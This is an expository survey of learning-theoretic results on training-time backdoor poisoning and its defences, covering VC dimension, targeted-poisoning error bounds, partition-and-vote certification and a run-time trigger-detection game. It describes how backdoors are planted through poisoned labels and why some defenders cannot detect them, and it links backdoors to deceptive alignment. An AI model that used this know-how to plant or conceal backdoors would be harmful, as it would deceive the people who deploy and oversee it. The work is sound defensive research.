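# Hypothesis class complexity and provable defence against training-time backdoors

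## What a backdoor is, what a hypothesis class is, and what a defence can promise

A training-time backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model by corrupting its training data. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but makes mistakes on inputs that carry a mark chosen by the attacker. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, give the example of a spam filter. An attacker takes typical spam emails, adds something a reader will not notice, such as an invisible pixel or an odd special character, labels the emails "not spam" and slips them into the training set. The filter learns to associate the mark with legitimate mail, so the attacker can get most spam through by adding it. Because the filter sorts everyone else's mail as well as before, its owner has little reason to suspect an attack.

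The mark is the *trigger*, though researchers also use that word for a whole input on which the backdoored model misbehaves. Manoj and Blum require that the mark not change the correct answer. Spam with an invisible pixel in it is still spam, so a filter that lets it through makes a real mistake. The *verifier* is the hidden rule that decides whether an email sets off the backdoor. Here it checks for one character, which a defender who learns of it can block. Other verifiers respond to a sentence structure or a writing style. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that blocking triggers one at a time fails against these verifiers, because the attacker can always write another trigger.

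Two numbers describe the attack. The *poisoning rate* η is the fraction of training examples that the attacker replaces. For example, 100 marked emails in a training set of 100,000 make η = 0.1%. Manoj and Blum prove that for some linear classifiers η can shrink towards zero while the attack still works, because its success there depends on the number of poisoned emails rather than their share of the training set. The *disagreement rate* ε is the fraction of ordinary inputs on which the clean function f and the backdoored function f* differ. Suppose they differ only on marked emails, and one ordinary email in a million carries the mark. A test on 10,000 fresh emails then has about a 1% chance of including one on which f and f* disagree.

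Whether a filter can contain such a rule depends on which functions the learner can output. Suppose a filter gives each email a score and calls it spam when the score exceeds a cut-off. An attacker who wants one high-scoring email let through must raise the cut-off above its score. This also lets through all the spam with scores between the old and new cut-offs, which any owner would notice. Suppose instead that the filter can have a cut-off plus one exception, a single score at which the answer flips. The attacker can place the exception at the email's score and leave the classification of every other score unchanged. The second filter comes from a richer set of functions, and one might suspect that richer sets generally make a defence harder to prove. Testing this requires a measure of richness.

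### Hypothesis classes and VC dimension

A *hypothesis class* is the set of functions from which a learner's or an attacker's model comes, such as all cut-offs on a score or all neural networks with a given architecture. The usual measure of its richness is the *VC dimension*, which goes back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1971. A class *shatters* a set of k points if its functions between them produce all 2^k ways of labelling those points 0 or 1. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, though the class need not shatter every set of d points.

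A threshold function on a line outputs 1 to the right of some cut-off and 0 to the left. Threshold functions can give a single point either label, but with two points they cannot label the left one 1 and the right one 0, so d = 1. Intervals, which output 1 inside and 0 outside, can label two points in all four ways, but with three points they cannot label the outer two 1 and the middle one 0, so d = 2.

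Half-planes, which output 1 on one side of a straight line in the plane and 0 on the other, have d = 3. If three points form a triangle, a line can separate any corner from the other two or leave all three on one side, which gives all eight labellings. No set of four points allows every labelling. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge, no half-plane can label it 0 and the corners 1. If the four points form a convex quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other, because the diagonals cross.

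The cut-off with one exception also has d = 3. Any labelling of three scores can be turned into a cut-off pattern with at most one flip, but the labelling 1, 0, 1, 0 of four scores needs two. Allowing the single exception that gave the spammer a free backdoor therefore raises the VC dimension from 1 to 3.

Parameter count is a poor substitute for VC dimension, and *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of lecture notes, rejects it for that reason. The standard counterexample is the class of functions that output 1 when sin(θx) is positive. It has one parameter, θ, but infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough oscillation can fit any labelling of suitably chosen points, however many there are. A finite class has VC dimension at most log₂ of its size, because shattering d points takes 2^d different functions. A network with 7 billion 16-bit weights can represent at most 2^(112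 billion) functions, so its VC dimension is at most 112 billion, which is finite but too large a bound to be of much use.

### How much data a class needs

VC dimension matters because it determines how many examples a learner needs in *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. An unknown distribution supplies inputs, an unknown target function labels them, and the learner sees m labelled examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must output a function that errs on at most a fraction α of fresh inputs from the same distribution. This must hold for every input distribution and every target function in the class. Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that the allowances for error and failure are both necessary, because no reasonable sample rules out every corner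 case and an unlucky sample may be unrepresentative.

Start with the *realizable* case, in which some function in the class fits the clean data perfectly, and suppose the class H is finite. The learner outputs any function that agrees with all m examples. Consider one bad function, with error above α. The chance that it agrees with every example is at most (1 − α)^m, which is at most e^(−αm). There are at most |H| bad functions, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|·e^(−αm). Setting this equal to δ gives

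m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / α.

Suppose an email has 20 yes/no features, and a filter can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it. The class then has 3^20 functions, about 3.5 billion. For α = δ = 1%, the formula gives a sample size of 2,658.

For infinite classes VC dimension takes the place of ln|H|. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, reviews the bounds. Any learner that fits its sample perfectly succeeds with a number of examples of order

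(d·log(1/α) + log(1/δ)) / α.

In the worst case, a learner needs at least order (d + log(1/δ))/α examples to reach error at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, where d is the VC dimension of the hypothesis class. Hanneke matched this bound by training many classifiers on overlapping parts of the data and taking their majority vote, which removed a factor of log(1/α) from the earlier upper bound.

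The proof of the lower bound, due in its essentials to Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant, uses d points that the class shatters. One point gets almost all the probability, and the other d − 1 share about 8α. With fewer than roughly (d − 1)/(32α) examples, the learner has a good chance of seeing at most half of these rare points. Because the class shatters the set, the labels the learner has seen carry no information about the rest, so it has to guess them. Guessing wrong on half of them gives an error of about 2α.

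The upper bound also implies that, with m examples, clean error is at most of order (d·log(m/d) + log(1/δ))/m, which falls to zero as m grows. Each new example is another chance to rule out a function that errs too often, so the highest error a surviving function can have keeps falling. A large d slows this fall but does not stop it. In the *agnostic* case, where no function in the class need fit perfectly, the learner can only approach the error of the best one. The classical bound on the number of examples needed to come within α of that error is of order d/α², as Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) recall in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*.

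The PAC guarantee does not protect the owner of the spam filter, because it only bounds the average error over ordinary inputs. A filter can have an error of one in a million and still be wrong on every marked email. The guarantee also assumes that all training examples are drawn honestly from the distribution. If an attacker who knows the test input controls a fraction η of them, the guaranteed error can have a floor of order dη, which more data at the same poisoning rate does not lower.

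### Possible in principle and possible in practice

The sample bound does not include the time needed to find a function that fits. For a finite class, one can try every function. According to Servedio, this makes even the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits learnable from polynomially many examples, but the number of circuits to try is exponential. For some classes, there is good reason to think no shortcut exists.

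Cryptography gives the clearest example. A *pseudorandom function family* is a set of functions indexed by a secret key. Anyone who holds the key can compute its function quickly, but no efficient observer without the key can tell the function from one that assigns outputs by coin flips. With 128-bit keys the class has 2^128 functions, so d is at most 128. The formula for finite classes gives about 9,300 examples at α = δ = 1%, so the class is easy to learn in the statistical sense. But a fast learner for it would predict outputs on inputs it had never seen, which is impossible for coin flips. The learner would therefore distinguish the family from random functions and break it. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) concludes that, if the basic assumptions of modern cryptography hold, learning must sometimes be impossible for computational reasons alone, even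 when data is plentiful.

Any claim that a class can or cannot be defended therefore needs a stated assumption about the defender's running time. A *statistical* result places no limit on it, while a *computational* result concerns *efficient* defenders, whose running time grows only polynomially with the input length and the inverse of the allowed failure probability. VC dimension governs statistical results, but the pseudorandom class shows that a small VC dimension d can be a poor guide to whether an efficient defender exists.

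### Five promises

"Defence" covers several different jobs:

- Train a model that resists poisoning. The defender controls the training and guarantees few errors even though the attacker has replaced a fraction η of the data.
- Decide whether a finished model has a backdoor, with no suspicious input to go on.
- Flag a trigger at run time. The defender holds the model and one incoming input, and must say whether that input is a trigger.
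- Reconstruct the verifier, so as to have a rule that separates triggers from other inputs in general.
- Mitigate: compute correct outputs from a possibly backdoored model without deciding whether it has a backdoor.

Proving one of these guarantees does not prove the others. A company that throws away a suspect filter and retrains on data it knows to be clean has removed any backdoor without learning whether there was one. With a perfect test for backdoored models, the company would learn that its filter is compromised but not which of today's emails are triggers. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study run-time flagging because cryptographic constructions can defeat a defender who must judge a model without a particular input to examine. Kaneko's theorems concern only reconstruction, and he notes that a defender might detect a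 backdoor, find one working trigger or remove the bad behaviour without learning the verifier.

Whether one promise implies another can depend on how error is measured. For example, reconstructing the verifier with low overall error may not let a defender flag triggers. If one email in a thousand is a trigger, the rule "no email is ever a trigger" agrees with the verifier 99.9% of the time but flags nothing. Kaneko's main lemma avoids this problem by bounding the error on triggers and the error on other inputs separately.

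What a defence can promise also depends on the defender's access to the model. With *black-box* access, the defender can only query the model. With *white-box* access, the defender can read its full description, including every weight. Even white-box access may not be enough for a defender with limited computing time, because a program can be fully readable and still infeasible to understand.

### What the attacker can touch

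The spammer in the opening example works through training data alone. Kaneko lists several routes by which information about a verifier can reach a model, including the labels of poisoned examples. An attacker may also optimise the training inputs against the verifier, tamper with the random numbers used in training, or write the backdoor directly into the weights. After training, the information can come from a secret supplied with the input or from an outside service that the model consults when it runs. Kaneko reserves "poisoning-based" for attacks in which information about the verifier enters training only through labels, and the training inputs come from the same distribution on which the attacker later judges the backdoor. This is narrower than ordinary usage, in which any corrupted training data counts as poisoning.

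Christiano and colleagues give the attacker even more freedom by letting it choose any function in the class as the backdoored one, provided that function disagrees with the clean one on the trigger and almost nowhere else. A defence proved against this attacker also works against one who poisons the training data, as long as the poisoned data produce one of these functions and the rest of the game stays the same. An impossibility proof does not automatically apply to data poisoning, because the function that defeats every efficient defender may be one that no set of poisoned labels could teach a model. This gap between the two attackers explains several apparent contradictions in the literature.

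Published results differ on how the richness of a class affects defence. For poisoned training data, Hanneke and co-authors showed in 2022 that the best guarantee against an attacker with a known target weakens as the VC dimension d grows. Christiano and colleagues find the same limit for run-time flagging: with unlimited computation, a defender can succeed with probability approaching 1 exactly when ε is vanishingly small compared with 1/d. Manoj and Blum focus instead on unused capacity, which they measure by *memorization capacity*, the number of sets of off-distribution inputs that a class can label arbitrarily while still agreeing with the true function on ordinary data. Computation can also set the limit. Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender can protect the class of polynomial-size circuits. Kaneko replies that poisoned labels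 cannot carry this computational hardness, because a procedure that installs a verifier from labelled examples is itself an efficient learner of that verifier. In 2024, Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed how to recover accurate outputs for certain structured classes without finding the backdoor.

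## The case that error under poisoning grows with VC dimension

Suppose a spammer can tamper with a spam filter's training data to get one particular email through. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) showed that, in the realizable case, the smallest error any learner can guarantee against such an attacker is proportional to the VC dimension d. This is the most direct support for the view that richer classes are harder to defend.

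### The attack and the result

The n training examples and the test input x, with its correct label y, all come independently from the same distribution. The attacker sees all of them and may replace up to ηn training examples with anything, including mislabelled copies of x. The learner trains on the altered set without knowing x, and then has to classify x. Hanneke and colleagues define the *η-adversarial risk* of a learner as the probability, over the training set S and the test example (x, y), that

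some S′ differing from S in at most ηn examples makes the learner misclassify x.

The attacker can choose a different poisoned training set S′ for each test input x. For example, a spammer who can control 100 training emails may choose a different 100 for each email he wants delivered. The risk is therefore the fraction of ordinary inputs on which an attacker could force an error by targeting each one separately. A model trained on any single poisoned set may err much less often.

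In the realizable case, the best achievable risk is Θ(dη), meaning it lies between two constant multiples of dη. Every class has a learner whose risk is at most 42dη on every realizable distribution. Every class, apart from a few trivial ones with at most two functions, also has a distribution on which every learner's risk is at least dη/32, or 1% if that is smaller. Both bounds hold when n is at least 1/η, the point at which the attacker can replace one example. Neither bound depends on n, so more data does not improve the guarantee at a constant poisoning rate.

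### The upper bound: many predictors and a vote

The learner that achieves the 42dη bound splits the training set into about 7ηn parts, trains a predictor on each and takes a majority vote. An attacker who replaces ηn examples can reach at most ηn parts, which is about a seventh of them and never more than a sixth after rounding. If fewer than a sixth of the predictors would have been wrong about x without the attack, then fewer than a third are wrong after it, and the majority is still right.

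The remaining step is to bound how often a sixth or more of the clean predictors are wrong. Each has only m examples, where m is about 1/(7η), so the learner needs a method that does well on small samples. Hanneke and colleagues use the *one-inclusion* rule, which David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994. The rule lists every labelling that the class can produce on the m examples and x, draws a line between any two labellings that differ at exactly one point, and puts an arrow on each line. If the m known labels leave the label of x open, exactly two labellings remain, and a line joins them. The rule predicts the label that x has in the labelling the arrow points to.

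For cut-offs on a line and three points, the possible labellings form the chain 111, 011, 001, 000. If all the arrows run from left to right, at most one leaves each labelling. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that in a class of VC dimension d one can always choose the arrows so that at most d leave each labelling. The rule errs only when the arrow leads away from the true labelling, so if each of the m + 1 points were used in turn as the test input, the rule would err on at most d of them. Since all the points come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the test input, and the probability of error is at most d/(m + 1).

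When m is about 1/(7η), this is at most 7dη, so on average at most a fraction 7dη of the clean predictors are wrong about x. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least a sixth of them are wrong is at most 6 · 7dη = 42dη.

The factor d comes from the amount of data each predictor needs. A richer class needs a larger part of the training set for each predictor, so there are fewer predictors to vote, and an attacker needs to corrupt fewer of them to change the result.

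### The lower bound: rare points that the attacker can overwrite

The lower bound uses d points that the class shatters. One of them gets almost all the probability, and each of the other d − 1 gets η/2. Coin flips decide the labels. However the coins land, some function in the class fits the labels, because the class shatters the points.

The test input x is one of the rare points with probability η(d − 1)/2. A rare point appears ηn/2 times in the training set on average, so with probability at least one half it appears no more than ηn times. The attacker can then overwrite every copy of x so that all of them carry the label 0 or all carry the label 1. The labels of the other points are independent of x's label, so they give the learner no information about it. If the learner predicts the label on the copies, the attacker can make that label wrong. If it predicts the same label either way,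 it is wrong half the time. Allowing for learners that randomise, the risk is at least η(d − 1)/16, which is at least dη/32 when d is 2 or more.

The standard lower bound for clean learning also uses shattered points that have low probability, but in that setting the learner fails because it has not yet seen them. Under poisoning, the learner may see each point hundreds of times and still be unable to tell whether its labels are genuine.

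### What this means in numbers

Suppose d = 10, η = 0.1% and there are a million training examples, of which the attacker replaces 1,000. Without an attack, the one-inclusion rule has an error of at most 0.001%. With the attack, dη is 1%. With a hundred million examples and the same poisoning rate, the bound on the clean error would fall to 0.00001%, but dη would still be 1%.

The "order of 1%" figure is rough because the constants in the theorems are loose. The theorems place the best achievable risk between 0.03% and 42%, though even 0.03% is about 30 times the clean error. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants, and they list narrowing the gap as an open problem.

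If the attacker controls a fixed number k of examples instead of a fixed share, then η = k/n and the floor is of order dk/n. For k = 1,000 and d = 10, that is 1% with a million examples, 0.1% with ten million and 0.01% with a hundred million. Collecting more data therefore helps against a spammer with 1,000 fake accounts, unless the new data come from a source he has corrupted at the same rate.

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, had already proved a version of this without the rates. If the number b of replaced examples grows more slowly than n, so that η tends to zero, every PAC-learnable class remains learnable under the attack. In their simplest proof, the learner trains on a random subsample of √(n/b) examples, which contains a poisoned example with probability at most √(b/n). With a million examples and b = 1,000, the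 learner would train on about 31 examples, with about a 3% risk that any are poisoned. As n/b grows, the subsample gets larger and the risk gets smaller.

This works only if the attacker cannot predict which examples the learner will pick. If the attacker can, Gao and colleagues also rely on a partition and a vote. They proved that an attacker with a constant share of the data can push the error on half-spaces towards one. The upper bound of 42dη implies that this can happen only when d is at least of order 1/η.

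Gao and colleagues' experiments weakly support the theory. They attacked nearest-neighbour classifiers, logistic regression, multilayer perceptrons and convolutional networks, and the methods with the highest clean accuracy tended to be the most vulnerable. Dropout and L2 regularisation, two common ways of restraining a model, did not help. They suggest that complex models fit their training data more closely, which makes them easier to mislead about one input. But the classifiers differ in much more than their complexity, so the experiments cannot show that VC dimension is the cause.

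### Partition and vote in practice

The vote was already in use as a defence before it became part of the theorem. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) assigns each training example to a part by hashing its contents, so that adding or deleting other examples cannot move it. It trains one neural network on each part and returns the class with the most votes. Inserting or removing one training example changes one part, and so at most one vote.

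Suppose 100 networks vote 70 to 30. Each vote that switches sides narrows the lead by two, so 20 changes to the training set can produce a tie. The prediction is certain to survive 20 changes if ties break in its favour, and 19 otherwise. Replacing an example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the new example may land in a different part.

Such a certificate applies to one prediction and needs no assumption about the distribution of the data or the VC dimension of the networks. The owner can compute it from a training set that is already poisoned, since it covers every training set within the stated distance, including the clean one. It guarantees only that the attack did not change the prediction, which may still be wrong.

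Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). In the table, the certified changes are the number of insertions or removals for which at least half of the test images are each guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Certified changes (median) | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one network |
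|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.20% | 73.94% |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 55.90% | 35.64% |

Nine changes on CIFAR-10 are 0.018% of the training set. Adding more voting networks hurts on CIFAR-10, because networks trained on only 200 photographs each are too inaccurate to build a lead in the vote. On MNIST, networks trained on 20 digits each are right only half the time, but 3,000 of them voting together are right 93% of the time.

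The MNIST result also shows that the VC dimension may matter little for a particular dataset. At η = 0.1%, the bound of 42dη exceeds 100% once d reaches 24, so it gives no guarantee for neural networks, whose VC dimension is far larger. But the vote only needs networks that can learn MNIST from 20 examples, rather than every distribution. The proof of the upper bound uses the VC dimension only to estimate how badly a predictor trained on a small part of the data can do in the worst case, and MNIST is far from the worst case.

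Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, turned this into a practical guide. They estimate how many parts a dataset can be split into by dividing its size by the number of examples the task requires. They tested the idea on 1.28 million downsized ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Training 16 narrower networks to vote took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for a single large one, but classifying 50,000 images took 119 seconds instead of 15.

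*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) generalises the same ratio. It conjectures that if a task requires N examples, no defence can tolerate more than about n/N poisoned examples in a training set of size n. If so, partition and vote with the most data-efficient learner available would be optimal up to a constant factor. A class of VC dimension d requires about d/α examples to reach error α. Substituting this for N gives a tolerable poisoning rate of about α/d, which matches the dη rule.

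Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, call partition methods the current state of the art against general poisoning. Their improvement covers attackers who can only change labels. Older certificates assume that one flipped label is enough to change a network's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many flips each network can withstand, then find the fewest flips that would overturn the whole vote. On CIFAR-10, their method with 10 parts certifies up to 26.5% more flips in the median than the older method with 1,000. The calculation is exact for infinitely wide networks, which are equivalent to simpler models called kernel methods.

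The parts also quickly become too small on other kinds of data. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), splitting the labels of a citation network into 100 parts cuts clean accuracy to just over 20%. A better training procedure generally restores it to between 70% and 80%. But if the attacker can corrupt both the labels and the links, the data support only about 10 parts, and almost no prediction is certifiably safe against even one change.

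Measured protection can be much better than certified protection. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports an attack that corrupts 10% of the preference data used to train OLMo-1B, a small language model, to insert a chosen subject into its output. For one subject, a vote among 20 models cut the attack's success rate from 35.7% to 1.49%. Ten percent is far more corrupted data than a 20-model vote could certify against, so the result is evidence of protection against this attack but doesn't guarantee protection against others.

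### Proper learners and noisy labels

A majority vote among half-spaces is usually not a half-space. An owner who wants a single function from the class, perhaps because it is faster to run or easier to interpret, needs a *proper* learner, one that always outputs a member of the class. Hanneke and colleagues construct one for half-spaces with a risk of at most 20d³η. They use the fact that some half-space agrees with the vote at every point where fewer than one in d of the voters disagrees with the majority. Requiring this near-unanimity adds two factors of d to the bound, one because the parts must be smaller and one because fewer predictors may be wrong. With d = 10, the bound is below 1 only if η is below 0.005%. Whether proper learners must have a risk this high is unknown, since the only lower bound is linear in d.

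In the agnostic case, even the best function in the class may make errors. Let OPT be its error rate. Hanneke and colleagues show that a vote keeps the risk to at most a constant multiple of OPT plus a term of order dη. If OPT is 10% and the multiple is 6, the first term alone allows an error of 60%. They also prove that no deterministic learner can get the multiple below 2, though the ideal would be 1.

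The proof reduces learning to predicting the label of a single input, which is 1 with probability p. A deterministic learner is then a fixed rule that turns a list of n past labels into a prediction. It must predict 0 when all the labels are 0 and 1 when they are all 1, or it fails when p is 0 or 1. Its chance of predicting 1 changes continuously with p, so for some p that chance is exactly one half. At this p, almost every list is close to one that produces the opposite prediction. For a million labels, changing about 3,800 (0.38%) is nearly always enough. The attacker can therefore make the learner wrong almost every time, while OPT is at most one half.

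Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, found that randomised learners avoid this problem. For the coin, the learner can pick about 1/η past labels at random and predict the majority among them. At η = 0.1%, it samples 1,000 labels, of which about one is poisoned. The number of 1s in such a sample typically varies by about 16 by chance, so one false label seldom changes the majority. The error exceeds OPT by order √η, or about 3%.

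For a general class, the learner of Chornomaz and colleagues picks a function at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the function's error on the training data. Replacing a fraction η of the data changes each function's training error by at most η, so the attacker can shift the probabilities only slightly. If the class is infinite, the learner first reduces it to a finite list of representative functions, using a random subsample small enough that it probably contains no poison. The excess error over OPT is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors.

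They also prove that no learner can do better, again up to logarithmic factors. When dη is below 1, √(dη) is larger than dη. With d = 10 and η = 0.1%, for example, √(dη) is 10%, compared with 1% in the realizable case. The constants are again loose, and the explicit upper bound exceeds 100% at these values. Vulnerability still grows with VC dimension when labels are noisy, but quadrupling d only doubles the excess error. More data does not remove the vulnerability at a constant poisoning rate, because for every learner there is one fixed distribution on which the attack succeeds at infinitely many sample sizes. The upper bound holds even if the attacker sees the learner's random bits before poisoning the data.

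### From a known target to a trigger

In all these theorems, x is an ordinary email that the spammer sends unchanged. A backdoor attacker also adds the invisible pixel before sending it. Gao and colleagues and Hanneke and colleagues both describe backdoors as poisoning combined with an attack at test time, but their theorems cover only the poisoning.

The certificate for a single vote carries over unchanged because it applies to any input the owner feeds to the networks. If they vote 70 to 30 that a marked email is spam, then 19 insertions or removals cannot have changed the result. According to Wang and Feizi, this protects the owner only if the mark does not fool models trained on clean data. If it does, the spammer does not need to poison the training data, and the vote will certify the wrong answer.

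The bound of 42dη does not carry over to marked emails. Its proof uses the distribution of x only to bound the error of the clean predictors. If their average error on marked emails is β, the rest of the proof shows that the poisoned vote errs on at most a fraction 6β of marked emails. But the one-inclusion rule no longer keeps β small, because marked emails do not come from the distribution that supplied the training data. A filter cannot learn from any amount of ordinary email how to treat a pixel that never occurs in it. A learner that ignores unfamiliar features will have a small β, while one that treats them arbitrarily may have a large one, even if both choose functions from the same class of VC dimension d.

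This also removes an apparent conflict with Manoj and Blum, who found linear classifiers for which a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough to plant a backdoor, however large the training set. With k fixed, dk/n falls to zero as n grows, so the poisoned examples become harmless for ordinary targets. They may still cause errors on marked inputs, because the additional clean emails never contradict the marked ones.

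The lower bound still holds in a narrower form. An attacker who can alter the test input can also leave it unchanged, so the error of a learner that has to withstand both kinds of attack is still at least of order dη, provided the attacker knows the target input before poisoning the data. Many backdoor attackers don't know it, because they plant one set of poisoned examples and later use it against inputs they had not seen when they planted it.

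The difference is large on the distribution used to prove the lower bound. Take d = 100, η = 0.1% and a million examples, so that the attacker can replace 1,000 of them. There are 99 rare points with about 500 copies each. If the learner gives each point its majority label, replacing about 250 copies of a point overturns its label. An attacker who knows the target can overturn whichever of the 99 points it is, and together these points make up almost 5% of inputs. An attacker who must choose one training set for all targets can overturn only about four points, or 0.2% of inputs. Raising d adds rare points but does not let this attacker overturn more of them.

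The factor d in the lower bound therefore depends on the attacker being able to fit the poison to a known target. A spammer can do this when trying to get one particular email through, but not when the trigger has to work on any email. Christiano and colleagues also let their attacker do this, by fixing the trigger before the attacker chooses the backdoored function, and VC dimension limits their run-time defender as well.

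## The case that run-time trigger detection obeys the same limit

A company that buys a finished spam filter may never see its training data. It has the filter and a supply of ordinary email, and for each new message it must either trust the filter's answer or flag the message as a possible trigger. Christiano and colleagues modelled this choice as a game. They found that even the best defender can lose with a probability proportional to dε, where d is the VC dimension of the class and ε, the disagreement rate, measures how much of the finished function the attacker may change. This matches the dη bound for poisoned training data, where η measures how much of the training set the attacker may change.

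### The game

The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. The game has five moves:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution produces the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, picks a backdoored function f* from the class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
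4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The defender wins by accepting the clean pair or rejecting the backdoored one, and also wins if the backdoored function breaks the rule in move 3. A defender who guesses wins half the time. A class is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if some method lets the defender win with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

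The defender gets the full description of one function, the input to judge and the value of ε. The defender can also draw as many random inputs as needed and see how the function labels them, but never sees both f and f*. Christiano and colleagues' theorem covers only functions that output 0 or 1. They suggest an extension to numerical outputs, in which f* must differ from f by at least 1 on the trigger while the average squared difference stays below ε.

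### Why the trigger must be random

The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains why defence would generally be impossible if the attacker could choose the trigger. The attacker could find two functions that agree on most inputs and use an input on which they disagree as the trigger. Either function could be the clean one, so the defender could not tell which was backdoored.

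Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple class. The inputs are strings of n bits, all equally likely, and each function outputs 1 on a single string and 0 on all the others. The VC dimension is 1, because no function in the class can label two strings 1. With 20-bit strings there are about a million functions. Any two of them disagree on exactly two strings, so the attacker can swap one for another once ε reaches about two in a million.

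Suppose the attacker sees the trigger x* before choosing the clean function f. The attacker chooses f to output 1 only on x*, and the backdoored function f* to output 1 only on another random string, z. The backdoor therefore removes an exception that the attacker built into f. In both the clean and backdoored cases, the defender receives a function that outputs 1 on one random string, together with an unrelated random input, which is x* in the backdoored case. After a small adjustment for the case where z and x* coincide, the two cases are identical, so no defender can win more than half the time.

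In the correct order, the attacker must choose f before knowing the trigger x*. Suppose f outputs 1 only on the string a. The trigger is almost never a, so f outputs 0 on it and f* must output 1. The only function in the class that does this is the one that outputs 1 only on x*. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function outputs 1 on the input it is given. This rule fails only when the random input or the trigger is a, which has about a one-in-a-million chance.

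Drawing the trigger even later would make the game too easy for the defender. If the attacker had to choose both functions before the draw, the functions would disagree on the trigger with probability at most ε, so almost every attack would break the rules.

### An attack on shattered points

When the moves are in the correct order, the VC dimension d determines the defender's best possible win rate up to a constant factor. Christiano and colleagues prove that some defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε against every attacker, and that for every defender, some attacker can hold the defender's probability of winning to at most the larger of 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 and one half. Both results allow the defender unlimited computing time.

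The attack uses d points that the class shatters. The attacker gives d − 1 of them, the rare points, probability ε each and puts the remaining probability on the last point, s. If (d − 1)ε exceeds 1, the rare points share the probability equally and s gets none. The attacker then flips a fair coin for the label of each rare point and chooses a function f with those labels and the label 0 at s. If the trigger is a rare point, f* reverses the label there and keeps the other labels. The class contains such a function because it shatters the points. If the trigger is s, the attacker gives up.

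Reversing the result of a fair coin gives another fair coin, so the labels of f* are just as random as those of f. In both cases, the defender sees a rare point with random labels. Reading the function's description does not help, because f and f* come from the same list of 2^(d−1) functions. The defender can safely accept s but has to guess on the rare points, which come up with probability (d − 1)ε, and half the guesses are wrong.

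With d = 10 and ε = 0.0001, the nine rare points make up 0.09% of inputs, so no defender can guarantee a win rate above 99.955%. With d = 10,001 and the same ε, the rare points make up the whole distribution, and the defender can do no better than chance. Raising d helps the attacker because each additional shattered point is another place to change the function undetectably.

### Relearning and voting

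The defender cannot trust the given function on a suspicious input, but knows that it agrees with f almost everywhere. The defender therefore labels random inputs with the given function, learns a new function from those examples, and compares the two functions' outputs on the suspicious input. If the new function outputs what f would have, a difference between the two outputs exposes the trigger.

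The sample must be large enough to learn from, but if it is too large, it will probably include inputs on which f* and f disagree, and the new function may then learn the backdoor too. Christiano and colleagues use about 1/(5ε) examples, so that at most one sample in five contains a disagreement. They repeat the procedure with fresh samples and take a majority vote. The defender rejects the input if more than half of the predictions differ from the output of the function being checked.

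Each prediction comes from the one-inclusion rule, which has an error of at most d/m when it learns from m − 1 examples. If the function is clean, the probability that more than half of the votes are wrong is at most 2d/m, by Markov's inequality.

If the function is backdoored, a vote can be wrong because its sample contains a disagreement, or because the rule would have mispredicted f even with correct labels. For half of the votes to be wrong, at least one of these causes must affect at least a quarter of them. The samples are independent, and each contains a disagreement with probability at most one fifth. With r votes, the probability that at least a quarter of the samples contain a disagreement is therefore at most e^(−r/200), by Hoeffding's inequality. The probability that the rule would mispredict f in at least a quarter of the votes, even with correct labels, is at most 4d/m, by Markov's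 inequality.

The coin in move 4 makes the clean and backdoored cases equally likely, so with enough votes the defender loses with probability at most about 3d/m. Since m is greater than 1/(5ε), this is less than 15dε.

More votes reduce only the errors that come from unlucky samples. All the votes are on the same input, so if the rule tends to get that input wrong, even a thousand votes can all be wrong. This is also why the proof needs a random trigger. The d/m bound holds for an input drawn from the same distribution as the examples, but an attacker who could choose the trigger would look for an input that the relearned functions tend to get wrong.

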